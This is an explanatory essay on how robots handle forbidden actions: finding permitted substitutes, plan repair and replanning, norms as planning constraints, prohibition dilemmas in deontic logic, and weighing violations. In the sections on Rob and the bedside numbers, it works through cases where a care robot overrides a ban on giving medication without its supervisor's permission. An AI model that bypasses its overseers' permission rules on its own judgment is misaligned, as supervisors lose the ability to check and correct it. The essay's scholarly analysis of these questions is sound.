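Suppose a one-armed care robot helps a patient take a morning tablet. Its script is to make tea, carry the cup to the bedroom, put it on the bedside table, hand over the tablet, and wait until the patient has swallowed it. The robot's list forbids putting an open cup of hot liquid within the patient's reach, so the check stops the robot at the third step.

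A permitted action, or a short sequence of them, can replace the forbidden step if it meets four conditions:

- It achieves what the forbidden step was for. The patient must be able to drink the tea, so putting the cup on a distant windowsill does not count.
- Its preconditions hold. The robot can cool the tea with cold water only if there is some in the room.
- The later steps still work. The robot could hold the cup while the patient sips from it, but it would then have no free hand for the tablet.
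- It breaks no other prohibition, either now or later in the script. Cooling the tea with milk is no use if the robot must not give this patient dairy products.

Let s be the current state, G the goal, and a₁, …, aₙ the steps after the forbidden one. A sequence B can replace the forbidden step if the robot can perform B, a₁, …, aₙ in that order from s, G holds at the end, and no action or state along the way is forbidden.

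The definition does not include the forbidden step, so B only has to reproduce those of the step's postconditions that the goal or a later step relies on. The definition is therefore only as good as the description of the goal. If G is "the patient has swallowed the tablet" and nothing in the script mentions a drink, the robot could leave the tea on the windowsill and have the patient swallow the tablet dry.

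There are four ways to get the tea script past the prohibition, and they change it to different degrees:

- Changing a parameter: the robot performs the same actions with a different object, such as a cup with a lid.
- Replacing the step: the robot pours the tea into a lidded beaker that is already on the bedside table.
- Modifying the script: the robot keeps every step and adds one, such as cooling the tea with water before putting it down.
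- Replanning from the current state: the robot drops the rest of the script, and a planner computes a new sequence that starts at the bedside with a cup of tea in the robot's hand. The robot might take the tea away and come back with juice.

Using a different cup is the smallest change, but the robot has to make it before pouring the tea. By the time the check stops the robot in the bedroom, the tea is already in an open cup.

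### Choosing the parameters before the plan starts

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that selects plans from a library based on its current beliefs and desires. The plans contain variables, which the agent fills in when it adopts a plan. *Nu-BDI*, by Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues, extends this design so that the values the agent fills in comply with its norms.

In their example, the plan for an emergency in a high-risk area X is to isolate X, evacuate the people in it to area Y, and reroute traffic through area Z. One norm forbids evacuating people to an unsafe area. Another requires the agent to reroute traffic through a nearby area, numbered between X + 1 and X + 3. Suppose the emergency is in area 2 and areas 3 and 6 are unsafe.

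The agent goes through the plan and attaches to each step the constraints from every norm that applies to it. It copies the constraints of an obligation unchanged and reverses those of a prohibition, so that a ban on Y = 3 becomes the requirement Y ≠ 3. The plan then looks like this:

- isolate(2)
- evacuate(2, Y), where Y ≠ 3 and Y ≠ 6
- reroute(2, Z), where 3 ≤ Z ≤ 5

Finally, the agent checks whether any choice of values satisfies all the constraints. Evacuating people to area 4 and sending traffic through area 5 would work, so the agent can adopt the plan. Meneguzzi and colleagues do this check in advance because it is inefficient to find out halfway that a plan breaks a norm. In an emergency it could also be dangerous, since the agent might already have sealed off an area with nowhere to send the people inside.

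The constraints also allow Z = 3, which would send traffic through an area too unsafe for evacuees. The agent can make this bad choice while complying with every norm, because the rule about unsafe areas covers only evacuation and not the rerouting step.

Area 4 might also become unsafe while people are on their way there, so an agent should check the constraints at the start and again before each step. If no values satisfy the constraints, the agent can try another plan from the library. It can also adopt a plan that violates a norm if the plan's utility outweighs the penalty. But it cannot add a step that no plan in the library contains.

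### The knife and the spoken warning

*Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) describes a human-robot interaction (HRI) in which a DIARC robot adds a step. Someone in a kitchen asks the robot for something to cut a tomato with, and the executive assembles a script with three parts: find an object, pick it up and bring it.

To find a suitable object, the robot uses a rule, with a confidence of 0.8, that sharp-edged things in a kitchen are for cutting. The robot is 0.95 confident that it sees a knife with a sharp edge and certain that it is in a kitchen, which gives a confidence of 0.76 that the knife is suitable. Other rules determine the grip. The robot should normally hold a knife by the blade and offer the handle, but this knife is dirty, so the robot takes it by the handle.

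Before the robot brings the knife, the software checks whether doing so would be morally acceptable. It has no stored example of someone approaching a person with a knife in a kitchen. It therefore uses a program called the Structure Mapping Engine, which compares situations by how their parts relate to each other, to find the most similar scenes in memory:

| Stored scene | Possible weapon? | Warning? | Outcome | Similarity score |
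|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone surprises a person from behind and hits them with a baseball bat | yes | no | bad | 0.4465 |
| Someone surprises a person from behind with flowers | no | no | good | 0.4285 |
| Someone carries a hot saucepan behind people and warns them | yes | yes | good | 0.2910 |

If the most similar scene is acceptable, the robot goes ahead. If not, the software modifies the script and repeats the comparison, returning an error if it runs out of modifications to try. Here the most similar scene is the attack with the bat, so the software adds a short spoken warning before the robot approaches. The saucepan scene then becomes the closest match, and the robot can still deliver the knife.

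Sarathy and colleagues present this as a proof of concept in a position paper. They report no trial with a robot and people and do not give the similarity scores after the change. The check is also fragile, because the bat scene leads the flower scene by only 0.018 in the original scores and the algorithm considers only the top match. A slightly different description of the kitchen could have put the flower scene first, and the robot would have walked up behind the cook with a knife without speaking.

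A minimum score would not easily fix this, because the scores are "not along any particular scale". The paper does not explain how the software arrives at a warning as the modification to add, and its algorithm sets no limit on the number of modifications. The warning may be the most important part of the example, but a programmer could have put it on a short list of things to try.

### Repairing a plan or starting again

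Planning researchers have mostly studied plans that break because an action fails or a resource disappears. A forbidden action creates a similar gap in the plan, although the robot could still perform it. The planner can either repair the old plan, keeping as much of it as possible, or replan from the current state.

*Plan stability*, by Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, compares the two strategies by how much of the old plan survives. It measures the difference between two plans by counting the actions that appear in only one of them. If the robot swaps one action for another, the difference is 2.

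*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested replanning and repair on travel itineraries after flights, hotels or attractions became unavailable. For replanning, a language model extracted the traveller's requirements and a solver built a new itinerary. For repair, the program IPyHOPPER replaced the affected part of the old itinerary and widened the repair only if that failed. In 500 cases with one disruption, some of which had no solution, the best replanner handled 97.0 percent correctly and IPyHOPPER 96.8 percent. When they found a new itinerary, IPyHOPPER kept about 93 percent of the original arrangements and the replanner only 65 percent.

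With two or three disruptions at once, the replanner succeeded in 93 percent of 200 cases and IPyHOPPER in 89 percent. IPyHOPPER again kept far more of the itinerary, 87 percent compared with the replanner's 57 percent. These results suggest trying repair first and replanning when the damage is extensive. However, Yuan and colleagues used constructed disruptions and warn that the differences may come from the particular programs rather than the strategies.

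Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, derives a similar rule from a mathematical model. An agent should repair shallow damage, replan after deep damage, and give up or call a human when even a fresh plan is not worth its cost. The depth of the damage is the share of the plan's actions that are broken or depend on a broken one, directly or through other actions. If one randomly chosen action in a plan of n actions breaks, the average number of actions that the agent has to recheck is

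1 + R/n

where R is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other. If all the actions are independent, R is 0 and the agent rechecks only the broken one. If every action depends on all the earlier ones, R is n(n − 1)/2 and the average is (n + 1)/2. For a five-step script like the one with the tea, that is three actions. A substitute with the same effects as the original step avoids most of this work, because the later steps keep everything they rely on. Tewari tests the mathematics on simulated cases, but not on a working robot.

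A new plan that differs little from the old one is easier for a person to check, but this is only one reason to preserve a plan. Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014), in *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, distinguish similarity to the old plan from respect for commitments, meaning what other people or robots count on because they know the plan. For example, a nurse may have arranged to visit at ten because the patient is supposed to have finished breakfast by then. In the paper's tests on simulated warehouses, pursuing one of these aims was a poor way to achieve the other.

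Fox and colleagues' measure of difference also ignores order. If the robot serves breakfast before the tablet instead of after it, the difference is zero, even if the patient should take the tablet on an empty stomach. The measure also counts every action equally. Replacing a mild painkiller with a strong one is a single swap, while telephoning a pharmacist and waiting for advice adds several actions. A repair program that minimises changes would therefore choose the strong painkiller, unless giving it is on the list of forbidden actions.

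### Norms that hold at every step of a plan

A planner needs the prohibitions as input, or it may return a plan that the executive then has to reject. Jackson and colleagues turn each norm into a constraint that must hold at every step of the plan. For each step k:

- "in context C, x is forbidden" becomes: C and x are not both true at step k
- "in context C, x is obligatory" becomes: C is not true at step k while x is false

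The planner combines these constraints with the starting state, the goal, and the preconditions and effects of the actions in one logical formula. A program called a solver then searches for values that make the formula true. Any solution it finds is a plan that reaches the goal and follows the norms.

In the validation scenario, a wheeled robot without arms goes to a corridor, a laboratory, a study room and a washroom, and in each a person tells it to report who is there. The robot has to make a noise to get people's attention, then photograph the room, then report. One norm forbids taking a picture in the washroom. The planner returned this sequence for every place except the washroom, where it found no plan.

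The robot recognised each place from scans of the room's shape. Jackson and colleagues recorded the scans beforehand to avoid gathering students during the COVID-19 pandemic, then played them back for the test. The robot did not carry out the plans.

An executive that checks each action only when it comes up would let the robot make a noise to get everyone's attention, since that is permitted in the washroom, and only then block it from taking the picture. The planner detects the conflict before the robot makes the noise.

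When there is no plan, the solver returns an "unsatisfiable core", a minimal set of conditions that cannot all be true together. In the washroom, the core identifies the conflict between taking a picture and being in that room. Jackson and colleagues want to use the core to explain refusals. The robot could say that it cannot report the occupants because that would require photographing people in a washroom, which is more helpful than saying that the task failed. A moral reasoner would need the same information to determine which prohibition an override would break. But a problem can have more than one core, so lifting the norm in one does not guarantee a plan.

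The core also depends on which actions are in the planner's description. A person with the same task would call through the washroom door and ask who was inside. The robot can speak, but the description did not include asking as a way to find out who is in a room, so the planner could not find this substitute. "No permitted plan exists" therefore means only that no permitted plan can be built from the actions in the description. Planners of this kind also usually limit plan length, and a longer plan might succeed.

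The norm's wording could cause another problem, because it forbids being in the washroom while the fact "did take picture" is true. In planning languages, a fact normally stays true until an action makes it false. If nothing resets this one, a robot that planned to photograph the corridor and then clean the washroom could not enter the washroom, even with its camera off. Jackson and colleagues' scenario does not test such a plan.

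### Blocked halfway

A permitted step can also leave the robot with only forbidden options. Suppose a care robot may help a patient into the bath but must never leave the patient alone in the water, and the towels are in another room. Helping the patient into the bath passes the check, but the robot must then either leave the patient alone to fetch a towel or lift the patient out wet and cold. A planner that treats the rule as a constraint on the whole plan would keep the same actions but have the robot fetch the towel first.

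Planning ahead cannot prevent every interruption, because people change their minds and rules come into force while a script is running. A planner that starts from the current state then has to account for what the robot has already done. Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues (2025), in *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared*, show that repair programs disagree about how to do this. (HTN stands for hierarchical task network, a form of planning that breaks tasks down into smaller ones using a library of methods.)

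In their example, a task consists of the actions a, b and c. After doing a and b, the robot finds that it cannot do c. The library has another method for the task, with the actions a′, b′ and c′. Two of the three programs they compare, SHOPFIXER and IPyHOPPER, would start the task again with the new method, so the robot does a, b, a′, b′ and c′ in total. The third, REWRITE, rejects this plan because no method in the library produces that whole sequence.

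Starting again is harmless if the robot has boiled water for tea and then serves juice instead. It is dangerous if the robot is relieving a patient's pain, has already given half a dose as a tablet, and then switches to a method that gives a full dose as syrup, because the patient ends up with one and a half doses. SHOPFIXER and IPyHOPPER would avoid the overdose only if the syrup method had a precondition about medicine already taken. REWRITE would avoid it without such a precondition, but would also reject serving juice after boiling the water.

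A designer could reduce the risk by marking irreversible steps, such as giving a drug, and having the executive check the rest of the script just before each one. For the steps that follow, the designer could also specify a safe way to stop, such as a permitted way to return a patient who is halfway out of bed.

### When the search runs out of time

A search for a substitute or a new plan, like the test for forbidden states, can time out without an answer. Yuan and colleagues point out that a timeout does not show that the problem has no solution.

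In their results, all 200 cases with several disruptions had a solution, and IPyHOPPER finished half of them within about 2.3 seconds. But in 12 cases it reached its 300-second limit without finding a solution. An executive that treated these timeouts as proof that no alternative existed would have been wrong in all 12 cases.

In the 2014 procedure, if the search stopped before finding a permitted alternative, the executive would call the moral reasoner, which might then recommend a forbidden action even though a permitted one was available. The executive should therefore report to the moral reasoner both that the search found nothing and how it ended. In an emergency, the robot may have to act before the search finishes, but the execution trace should then record that a permitted alternative may have existed.

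### Asking, waiting and doing part of the task

A robot can almost always ask a person, wait or do only part of the task, and few lists of forbidden actions would include these options. A strict definition of substitution would usually exclude them because none has the same effect as the forbidden action, but they can still be the best thing for the robot to do.

If an action is forbidden only because the robot lacks permission, the script can add a step in which the robot asks for it. If the supervisor agrees, the robot can carry out the original step. But the robot has to ask someone with the authority to lift the rule. The person who wants a report on the washroom, for example, cannot give permission on behalf of the people inside. Asking can also help when several plans are permitted, and Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version of their planner could ask a human to choose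 one.

Waiting helps if the prohibition will expire or the situation will change. The tea cools down after ten minutes, and the ban on a second tablet ends six hours after the first. The robot needs a reason to expect the change and a time limit for waiting. In the washroom, waiting for everyone to leave would not help, because the norm is about the room and not the people in it.

Doing part of a task is useful when the parts have value on their own. In the medication script for Rob, the prohibition on giving the tablet stopped the whole script, so the robot also failed to watch the patient. Partial satisfaction planning, which Talamadupula and colleagues use, could avoid this. Each goal has a penalty for leaving it unmet, and the planner looks for the plan with the best overall result. If pain relief and observation were separate goals and the prohibition stayed a strict constraint, the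 robot would withhold the tablet but keep watching the patient. The designer has to identify tasks that are worse half done than not done at all, such as changing a wound dressing when the robot is allowed to take off the old one but not to put on a new one.

Counting any of these as a substitute is risky because a robot can nearly always wait. If waiting always counts, the robot will stand beside a patient in severe pain and never consider an override. But if waiting never counts, the robot may consider giving a forbidden drug when the supervisor would have called back in two minutes. A designer could let the robot wait for a limited time, based on how quickly the harm is growing, and have the executive invoke the moral reasoner when that time is up.

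## When every option is forbidden

If a robot has failed to find a substitute, has run out of time to wait, and has no permitted way to continue its script, it can still stop. But sometimes stopping is forbidden too, and then the robot will violate a prohibition whatever it does.

### Repairing a simple rule

Scheutz's repairs to a simple decision rule end in a situation where every option is forbidden. He states them abstractly, so the example here is a hospital robot with the rule "when the laundry basket is full, drive down the corridor to the laundry room". One night, a fallen patient is lying across the corridor.

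The rule would send the robot into the patient, so the designer adds a check that blocks any action in a set of impermissible actions. The robot now stops in front of the patient and waits for the situation to change. It no longer injures anyone, but it also does not help a person lying on the floor.

The designer therefore adds "no action" to the set. Standing still is now a violation, but the robot does it anyway because the rule names only one action, driving on, and leaves it nothing else to choose from.

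In the next repair, the robot takes every action that its decision mechanism proposes in the situation, removes the impermissible ones, and performs the best of the rest. It can now call a nurse, for example, but its choice depends on how it ranks the actions. A robot that ranks them by how soon the laundry arrives would take the basket along another corridor instead, if that is permitted.

This repair fails when no permitted action remains. Suppose the hospital network is down, so the robot can't call anyone. Its rules forbid it to lift patients, leave a fallen patient alone, or do nothing, so it stands still again.

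Scheutz then considers having the robot fall back on the action with the highest utility, permitted or not. This always produces an action, but the laundry robot's utilities measure how well it delivers laundry, so it would leave the patient and deliver the towels. The designer can add moral penalties to the calculation, but Scheutz points out that non-moral factors may still decide the outcome. A robot might carry a severely wounded person to hospital under one set of energy requirements, and only call for help and wait under another, although energy should make no difference here.

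Finally, he raises the objection that "rights trump utility", an idea he takes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. This would keep killing out of the comparison altogether. It stops the robot from killing someone for a large enough gain elsewhere, but it can again leave the robot with no permitted action. In another of Scheutz's examples, a boy chasing a ball runs in front of a self-driving car that cannot brake in time. The car can swerve into a parked car, but somebody is sitting in it. If both options count as killing, the self-driving car is not allowed to compare them and has no rule left to follow.

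### Whether a way out exists

In these rules, "everything is forbidden" means that every action the software has proposed is forbidden. The laundry robot could shout until somebody came, but if the software never proposes shouting, the robot faces a dilemma that a person in the same corridor would not.

Kasenberg, Sarathy and colleagues (2018), in *Quasi-Dilemmas for Artificial Moral Agents*, call this kind of situation a moral quasi-dilemma. The agent knows several courses of action, possibly including inaction, and each violates some moral requirement. It does not immediately know of an option that violates none, but such an option may exist. In their example, you are in the cockpit of a train whose brakes have failed, and five workers are on the track ahead. You have ten seconds to use a switch that would send the train onto another track with one worker on it. The cockpit is full of other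 buttons and levers, and one of them might stop the train.

An agent can rarely rule out every possible plan, so it can rarely be sure that such a problem has no solution. If it treats a solvable problem as a dilemma, it is certain to violate a rule. Kasenberg and colleagues therefore want the agent to keep searching for as long as it can, while leaving enough time to carry out the least bad option it has found.

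Thinking about more plans only takes time, whereas trying actions with unknown effects can make matters worse. For example, pulling an unknown lever might speed up the train. But shouting and waving at the workers is very unlikely to hurt anyone, and Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that an agent may be obliged to try harmless actions like this. They did not build an agent that does any of this. They also leave open how much people would blame a robot that spent its ten seconds looking for a better option and found none.

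### Doing nothing as an option

The effect of forbidding "no action" depends on the robot. In software, no action usually means no new command. A parked laundry robot then stays where it is, but a moving car keeps going and hits the boy. A robot halfway through lifting a patient may hold on or let go, depending on what its motors do without instructions. The designer has to decide which of these behaviors counts as no action.

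In the 2014 procedure, the executive never checks whether letting the script fail is forbidden. Only the moral reasoner, if there is one, evaluates what happens if the robot doesn't act.

Another moral question is whether a robot can be forbidden to let something happen in the same way as it can be forbidden to do something. Rajczi (2002), in *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas*, argues that the possibility of dilemmas depends on the answer. He is concerned with absolute prohibitions, which hold whatever there is to gain by breaking them. The usual examples, such as murder and torture, are all actions that people perform freely. Even the ban on letting one's children starve is not absolute, because if a parent could feed them only by murdering someone and taking the victim's food, most people would still say that the murder is forbidden.

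If absolute prohibitions cover only what people freely do, they can never rule out every option, because a person can always do nothing. If some force makes doing nothing impossible, the person isn't acting freely and breaks no prohibition. The dont-disturb constraints in Weld and Etzioni's planner also never ruled out every option, because an agent that did nothing satisfied all of them.

A violation is therefore unavoidable only if allowing something to happen is absolutely forbidden. Rajczi considers a case where torturing a terrorist is the only way to prevent a bombing. If only torture is absolutely forbidden, the agent should not torture. If neither torture nor letting people die is absolutely forbidden, the agent weighs the reasons. A dilemma arises only if torture and letting people die are both absolutely forbidden.

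Opponents object that nobody can believe in an absolute ban on letting a million people die, because letting 900,000 die is not a different kind of act. The ban would depend on the amount of harm, which an absolute ban is not supposed to do. Rajczi replies that the ban could be on letting anyone die at all. This answers the objection but has a serious drawback, since a person who could save only one of two strangers would break the ban whichever one they saved. The ban is more plausible for someone with a specific responsibility, such as a lifeguard or a robot in charge of one patient.

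Forbidding only what the robot does is also difficult, because the robot often doesn't know what its actions will do. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), an agent can rush to save a drowning person, at the risk of pushing someone else off a bridge into dangerous water, or wait until that person has moved aside. If the ban on pushing people covers every risk of pushing them, the agent must wait, and could hardly ever move near anyone. If it covers only some risks, someone has to decide how large a risk is acceptable, which will depend partly on how urgently the drowning person needs help.

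The moral reasoner can recommend overriding the entries on DIARC's list, so they are not absolute in Rajczi's sense. A list like this can easily cover every option, including doing nothing, but that doesn't mean every option is wrong once the robot has considered everything.

### The conflict in deontic logic

In the bedside story, Rob has no permission and the patient is in pain. If D stands for "Rob administers the drug", Rob's two rules imply both O¬D and OD.

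Scheutz and Malle call a situation an obligation dilemma if more than one feasible action is obligatory, and a prohibition dilemma if all feasible actions are forbidden. How far these differ depends on what "obligatory" means. The philosopher Peter Vallentyne separates two senses, as Vallentyne (1992), in *Moral Dilemmas and Comparative Conceptions of Morality*, explains:

- An action is weakly obligatory if no alternative to it is permissible.
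- An action is strongly obligatory if no alternative to it is permissible and the action itself is permissible.

Two incompatible actions can't both be strongly obligatory, because each would have to be both permissible and impermissible. They can both be weakly obligatory, but only if no action is permissible, so every dilemma between weak obligations is also a prohibition dilemma. In Rob's dilemma, for example, giving the drug and withholding it are both weakly obligatory and both forbidden, so weak obligation doesn't help Rob choose between them.

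Standard deontic logic excludes cases where every option is forbidden by assuming that, for any action, either doing it or not doing it is permissible. Vallentyne rejects this assumption. A club could have a rule that absolutely forbids breaking a promise. The rule is coherent, but a member who makes two conflicting promises has no permitted option. Morality may differ from club rules in this respect, but he thinks this requires a moral argument and doesn't follow from logic.

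This matters for anyone who programs a moral reasoner. Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012) describe "deontic explosion", in which a single conflict makes everything obligatory:

(OA ∧ O¬A) → OB, for any B

Standard deontic logic has this property. If Rob's software used that logic and contained both duties, it could derive a duty to empty the medicine cabinet into the sink. The moral reasoner must either use a logic that tolerates conflicts or find and resolve them before drawing any other conclusions.

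Scheutz and Malle also show how to get a contradiction from a dilemma by assuming that "ought implies can". With C for "the agent can", the argument is:

1. OA (assumption)
2. OB (assumption)
3. ¬C(A ∧ B) (the agent cannot do both)
4. O(A ∧ B) (from 1 and 2)
5. C(A ∧ B) (from 4, because ought implies can)
6. Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other.

Line 4 also assumes the agglomeration principle, that an agent who ought to do each of two things ought to do both together. Suppose a robot has a duty to be at one patient's bedside at nine and another duty to be at a second patient's bedside, on a different floor, at the same time. It can fulfil either duty but not both. Without agglomeration, it has no duty to be in two places at once, and the contradiction disappears. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, some philosophers who believe in dilemmas, such as Bernard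 Williams, reject agglomeration, while others, such as E. J. Lemmon, reject "ought implies can".

Rejecting agglomeration is not enough to make Rob's duties consistent with standard deontic logic. Together, OD and O¬D directly violate a more basic principle, OA → ¬O¬A, under which no action is both obligatory and forbidden. Even most philosophers who accept dilemmas acknowledge that this principle is hard to give up.

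### Testing Rob's way out

Scheutz and Malle resolve the conflict by letting the ban on giving the drug lapse together with the duty to obtain permission. But "ought implies can" cancels only the duty. Applied to the ban, the principle is O¬D → C¬D (if Rob ought not to give the drug, he can refrain from giving it). Rob can still refrain, so the principle does not cancel the ban.

Scheutz and Malle's formal version of the dilemma contains only the ban and the duty to relieve pain, not the duty to obtain permission. In the story, Rob has to get permission *before* giving medication. If P stands for "Rob has permission", we can write this as O(D → P), a duty to make sure that Rob has permission if it gives the drug. Rob can fulfil this duty by not giving the drug, even when the connection is down.

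A better version of their argument uses standard deontic logic, in which O(D → P) and OD together imply OP, a duty to have permission. Rob can't get permission, so by "ought implies can" it has no such duty. Therefore O(D → P) and OD can't both be true, and Rob has to drop one, but the logic doesn't determine which. Rob could just as well conclude that it has no duty to give the drug.

To get the result that Scheutz and Malle want, Rob needs another premise about the ban, and the most promising one concerns the ban's purpose. Suppose the hospital requires permission only so that somebody checks that the drug is safe for this patient, and a rule does not apply when its purpose has already been achieved. Then the ban does not apply, because Rob knows that the drug is safe.

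The ban could also exist because the supervisor is keeping track of what several carers give the same patient, or because the hospital doesn't trust a robot's judgment about whether a drug is safe. In the second case, the supervisor is supposed to check Rob's belief that the drug is safe. Rob would have to know why the rule exists, but a list of forbidden actions doesn't include reasons.

The designer could instead write the exception into the rule. For example, Rob might be allowed to give one dose from an approved list if the pain is severe and the supervisor has not answered for fifteen minutes. Rob would then have no dilemma and need no override. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alan Donagan likewise held that moral rules are absolute but contain unstated conditions that account for their apparent exceptions. For a robot, somebody has to state those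 conditions in advance.

### From an order to a duty to harm

Scheutz and Malle derive a second dilemma from an order. A robot must not harm anybody and must obey its user, who orders an action A that necessarily harms someone:

1. O¬harm (the robot ought not to cause harm)
2. OA (the robot ought to do A)
3. □(A → harm) (A necessarily causes harm)
4. O harm (from 2 and 3)

Lines 1 and 4 conflict. Line 4 relies on the principle that if A necessitates B and A is obligatory, then B is obligatory. Scheutz and Malle call this principle widely accepted, but it has a well-known problem, the Good Samaritan paradox, which the logician Arthur Prior published in 1958. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* gives a version in which Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed. Jones helping Smith, who has been robbed, necessitates that Smith has been robbed, so by the principle it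 ought to be the case that Smith has been robbed. Similarly, if a robot has a duty to dress a patient's wound, the principle implies that the patient ought to have a wound.

The principle would still give strange results if it were limited to what the agent brings about. That limit would exclude the wound, which comes before the dressing, but not the harm in Scheutz and Malle's example, which comes from the action. If an army medic has to amputate a soldier's leg to save his life, without enough anesthetic, the limited principle implies that the medic has a duty to cause pain. It seems more accurate to say that the medic has a duty to amputate and that the pain is a side effect. Scheutz and Malle themselves want robots to distinguish means, ends and side effects, and the principle does not make that distinction.

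Rejecting line 4 removes the duty to harm but not the conflict, because lines 1 to 3 already give the robot two duties it can't fulfil together. Resolving the conflict requires examining the duties themselves. A duty never to cause harm is too strong, as the medic's case shows, and so is a duty to obey every order.

The paradox also affects the check for forbidden states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic*, Prior's own version was about prohibitions, with whatever implies something forbidden being itself forbidden. Scheutz and Malle's executive tests goals this way. Suppose "the patient has fallen" is a forbidden state and the robot's goal is "the patient who has fallen is back in bed". The goal implies the forbidden state, so the check blocks the robot from helping. Likewise, a robot that had spilled tea could not mop it up, because a mopped-up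 spill implies a spill. Weld and Etzioni's planner avoided this by ignoring effects that were already true at the start. DIARC's check would need a similar exception.

Scheutz and Malle use "dilemma" for any apparent conflict between moral requirements, and set aside whether such conflicts are genuine. They argue that dilemmas in this broad sense are everywhere, because a robot faces one whenever someone orders it to do or not do something and either choice would harm somebody. For example, a robot faces a dilemma when a nurse tells it to give an injection, since the needle hurts and so does the untreated illness, though few people would hesitate over that choice.

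### Whether genuine dilemmas exist

Philosophers usually define a moral dilemma more narrowly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dilemma is genuine only if the agent ought to do each of two things, can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. In Plato's example, a man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since gone mad. The case fails the last condition because the duty to prevent harm clearly overrides the duty to return the weapon.

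Kant, Mill and W. D. Ross assumed that a good moral theory leaves no room for genuine dilemmas. Those who agree with them can say that one requirement always overrides the other, even if the agent can't tell which. This may well describe Rob, whose problem would then be a lack of knowledge.

The hardest cases are those in which a single rule produces both requirements. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a concentration camp forces Sophie to choose which of her two children will die, and tells her that both will die if she refuses. She has the same duty to protect each child, so neither duty can override the other. Philosophers who deny that moral dilemmas exist reply that her duty is only to save one of them, and that saving either child fulfils it. This reply is convincing when two strangers are drowning and a rescuer can reach only one. Some philosophers find it less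 convincing in a prohibition dilemma like Sophie's, where every option seems forbidden.

Those who think real moral dilemmas exist also appeal to guilt. Sophie will feel guilty whichever child she saves, and we would think less of her if she didn't. If guilt is appropriate only when someone has done wrong, she does wrong either way. The usual reply is that she should feel deep regret, which doesn't require wrongdoing, as when the medic regrets the soldier's pain. Calling her feeling "guilt" therefore assumes that she did wrong, which is what the argument is supposed to prove.

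Vallentyne traces the disagreement to the standard that an action has to meet to be permissible. There is always a permissible action if it only has to be good enough compared with the alternatives, for instance at least as good as half of them, but there may be none if it has to meet a fixed standard, such as breaking no promise. Vallentyne (1989) had argued earlier, in *Two types of moral dilemmas*, that the case against obligation dilemmas is much stronger than the case against prohibition dilemmas, the kind that a robot with a list of forbidden actions would run into.

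In *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, Sayre-McCord (2013) defines a genuine dilemma as a situation in which the agent does something wrong, and so deserves blame or guilt, whatever the agent does. He points out that the less calling an action wrong implies, the less it matters whether such situations exist.

A robot has to choose something in either case, and both sides could agree that it should take the least bad option, but they would describe its choice differently. Someone with a comparative standard would say that the option was permissible and that the robot's list of forbidden actions was too simple for the situation, while someone with a fixed standard would say that the robot did something forbidden even though it chose as well as it could. DIARC's override is compatible with both descriptions, because the action stays on the list after the robot performs it.

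## Ways to weigh the violation against the failed task

When the executive finds no permitted action or plan, the moral reasoner has to compare performing the forbidden action with letting the script fail. Scheutz and Malle do not explain how. Other researchers have proposed methods that assign a number to each violation, rank violations without numbers, count them, or test each plan separately.

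### The bedside case in numbers

A small calculation with invented numbers shows what such a comparison involves. Suppose that giving the tablet without permission costs 10 points, whatever happens afterwards. The patient's pain costs 4 points an hour, and Rob will not reach the supervisor for three hours. The tablet ends the pain at once, but with probability p it causes an unforeseen reaction, which costs 200 points. The two options then have these average costs:

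- withholding the tablet: 3 × 4 = 12
- giving the tablet: 10 + 200p

Rob should override the ban only if 10 + 200p is less than 12, so p must be below 1 percent. In Scheutz and Malle's story, Rob knows that the drug has no side effects, so p is zero and overriding is better by 2 points. A real robot might be only 98 percent sure that it was holding the right tablet. If a wrong tablet would cause the reaction, the average penalty for giving it would be 14 points, and the robot should withhold it.

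The result is also sensitive to the other numbers. If the violation counts for 11 points instead of 10, the highest acceptable risk falls from 1 percent to half a percent. At 12 points, no risk is low enough. Nobody can say to within 10 percent how bad it is to bypass a supervisor, so the calculation can't settle a case this close. The calculation is more useful when the difference is large. If the pain would last a whole day, withholding the tablet counts for 96 points, and Rob should give it unless the risk of a reaction is 43 percent or more.

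Rob can also delay the decision. Suppose the outage is equally likely to last one hour or five, which still averages three. Rob could wait an hour and override only if the connection is still down. Suppose also that the supervisor, if reached, approves the tablet and can rule out a reaction. The expected penalty for this policy is 4 points for the first hour plus half of 10 + 200p, or 9 + 100p in total. With p at half a percent, the penalty is 9.5 points for waiting first, 11 for giving the tablet immediately and 12 for withholding it throughout. A moral reasoner that only compares "override" with "fail" would miss the option of waiting first, which is the best of the three.

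### Weighted norms and the vacuum robot

*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) presents a method that scores whole courses of action by how badly they violate norms. Each norm has a weight and a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. The method models the robot's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another.

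The method works as follows:

1. A program turns each norm's formula into an automaton, a simple machine that changes state as events occur and so tracks whether the robot is keeping the norm.
2. At each time step, the robot chooses an ordinary action and decides for each norm whether to keep or suspend it. If it suspends a norm, the automaton ignores that step and the robot pays the norm's weight.
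3. The cost of a course of action is the sum of these payments. A payment at step t counts only γᵗ times its full amount, where γ is a discount factor just below 1.
4. Before the robot starts, the program calculates which choices in each state lead to the lowest expected cost.

A suspension lasts for one step, much as an override in the 2014 procedure permits a forbidden action only once.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on a simulated vacuum cleaning robot in two rooms. A simulated human wanders between the rooms and makes messes. The robot has up to four norms:

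| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Don't talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Don't get damaged | 200 |
| Don't injure people or allow them to come to harm | 40,000 |

Cleaning is the robot's task, but the table lists it as a norm like the others. Unlike in the 2014 procedure, failing the task is therefore weighed on the same scale as breaking a prohibition.

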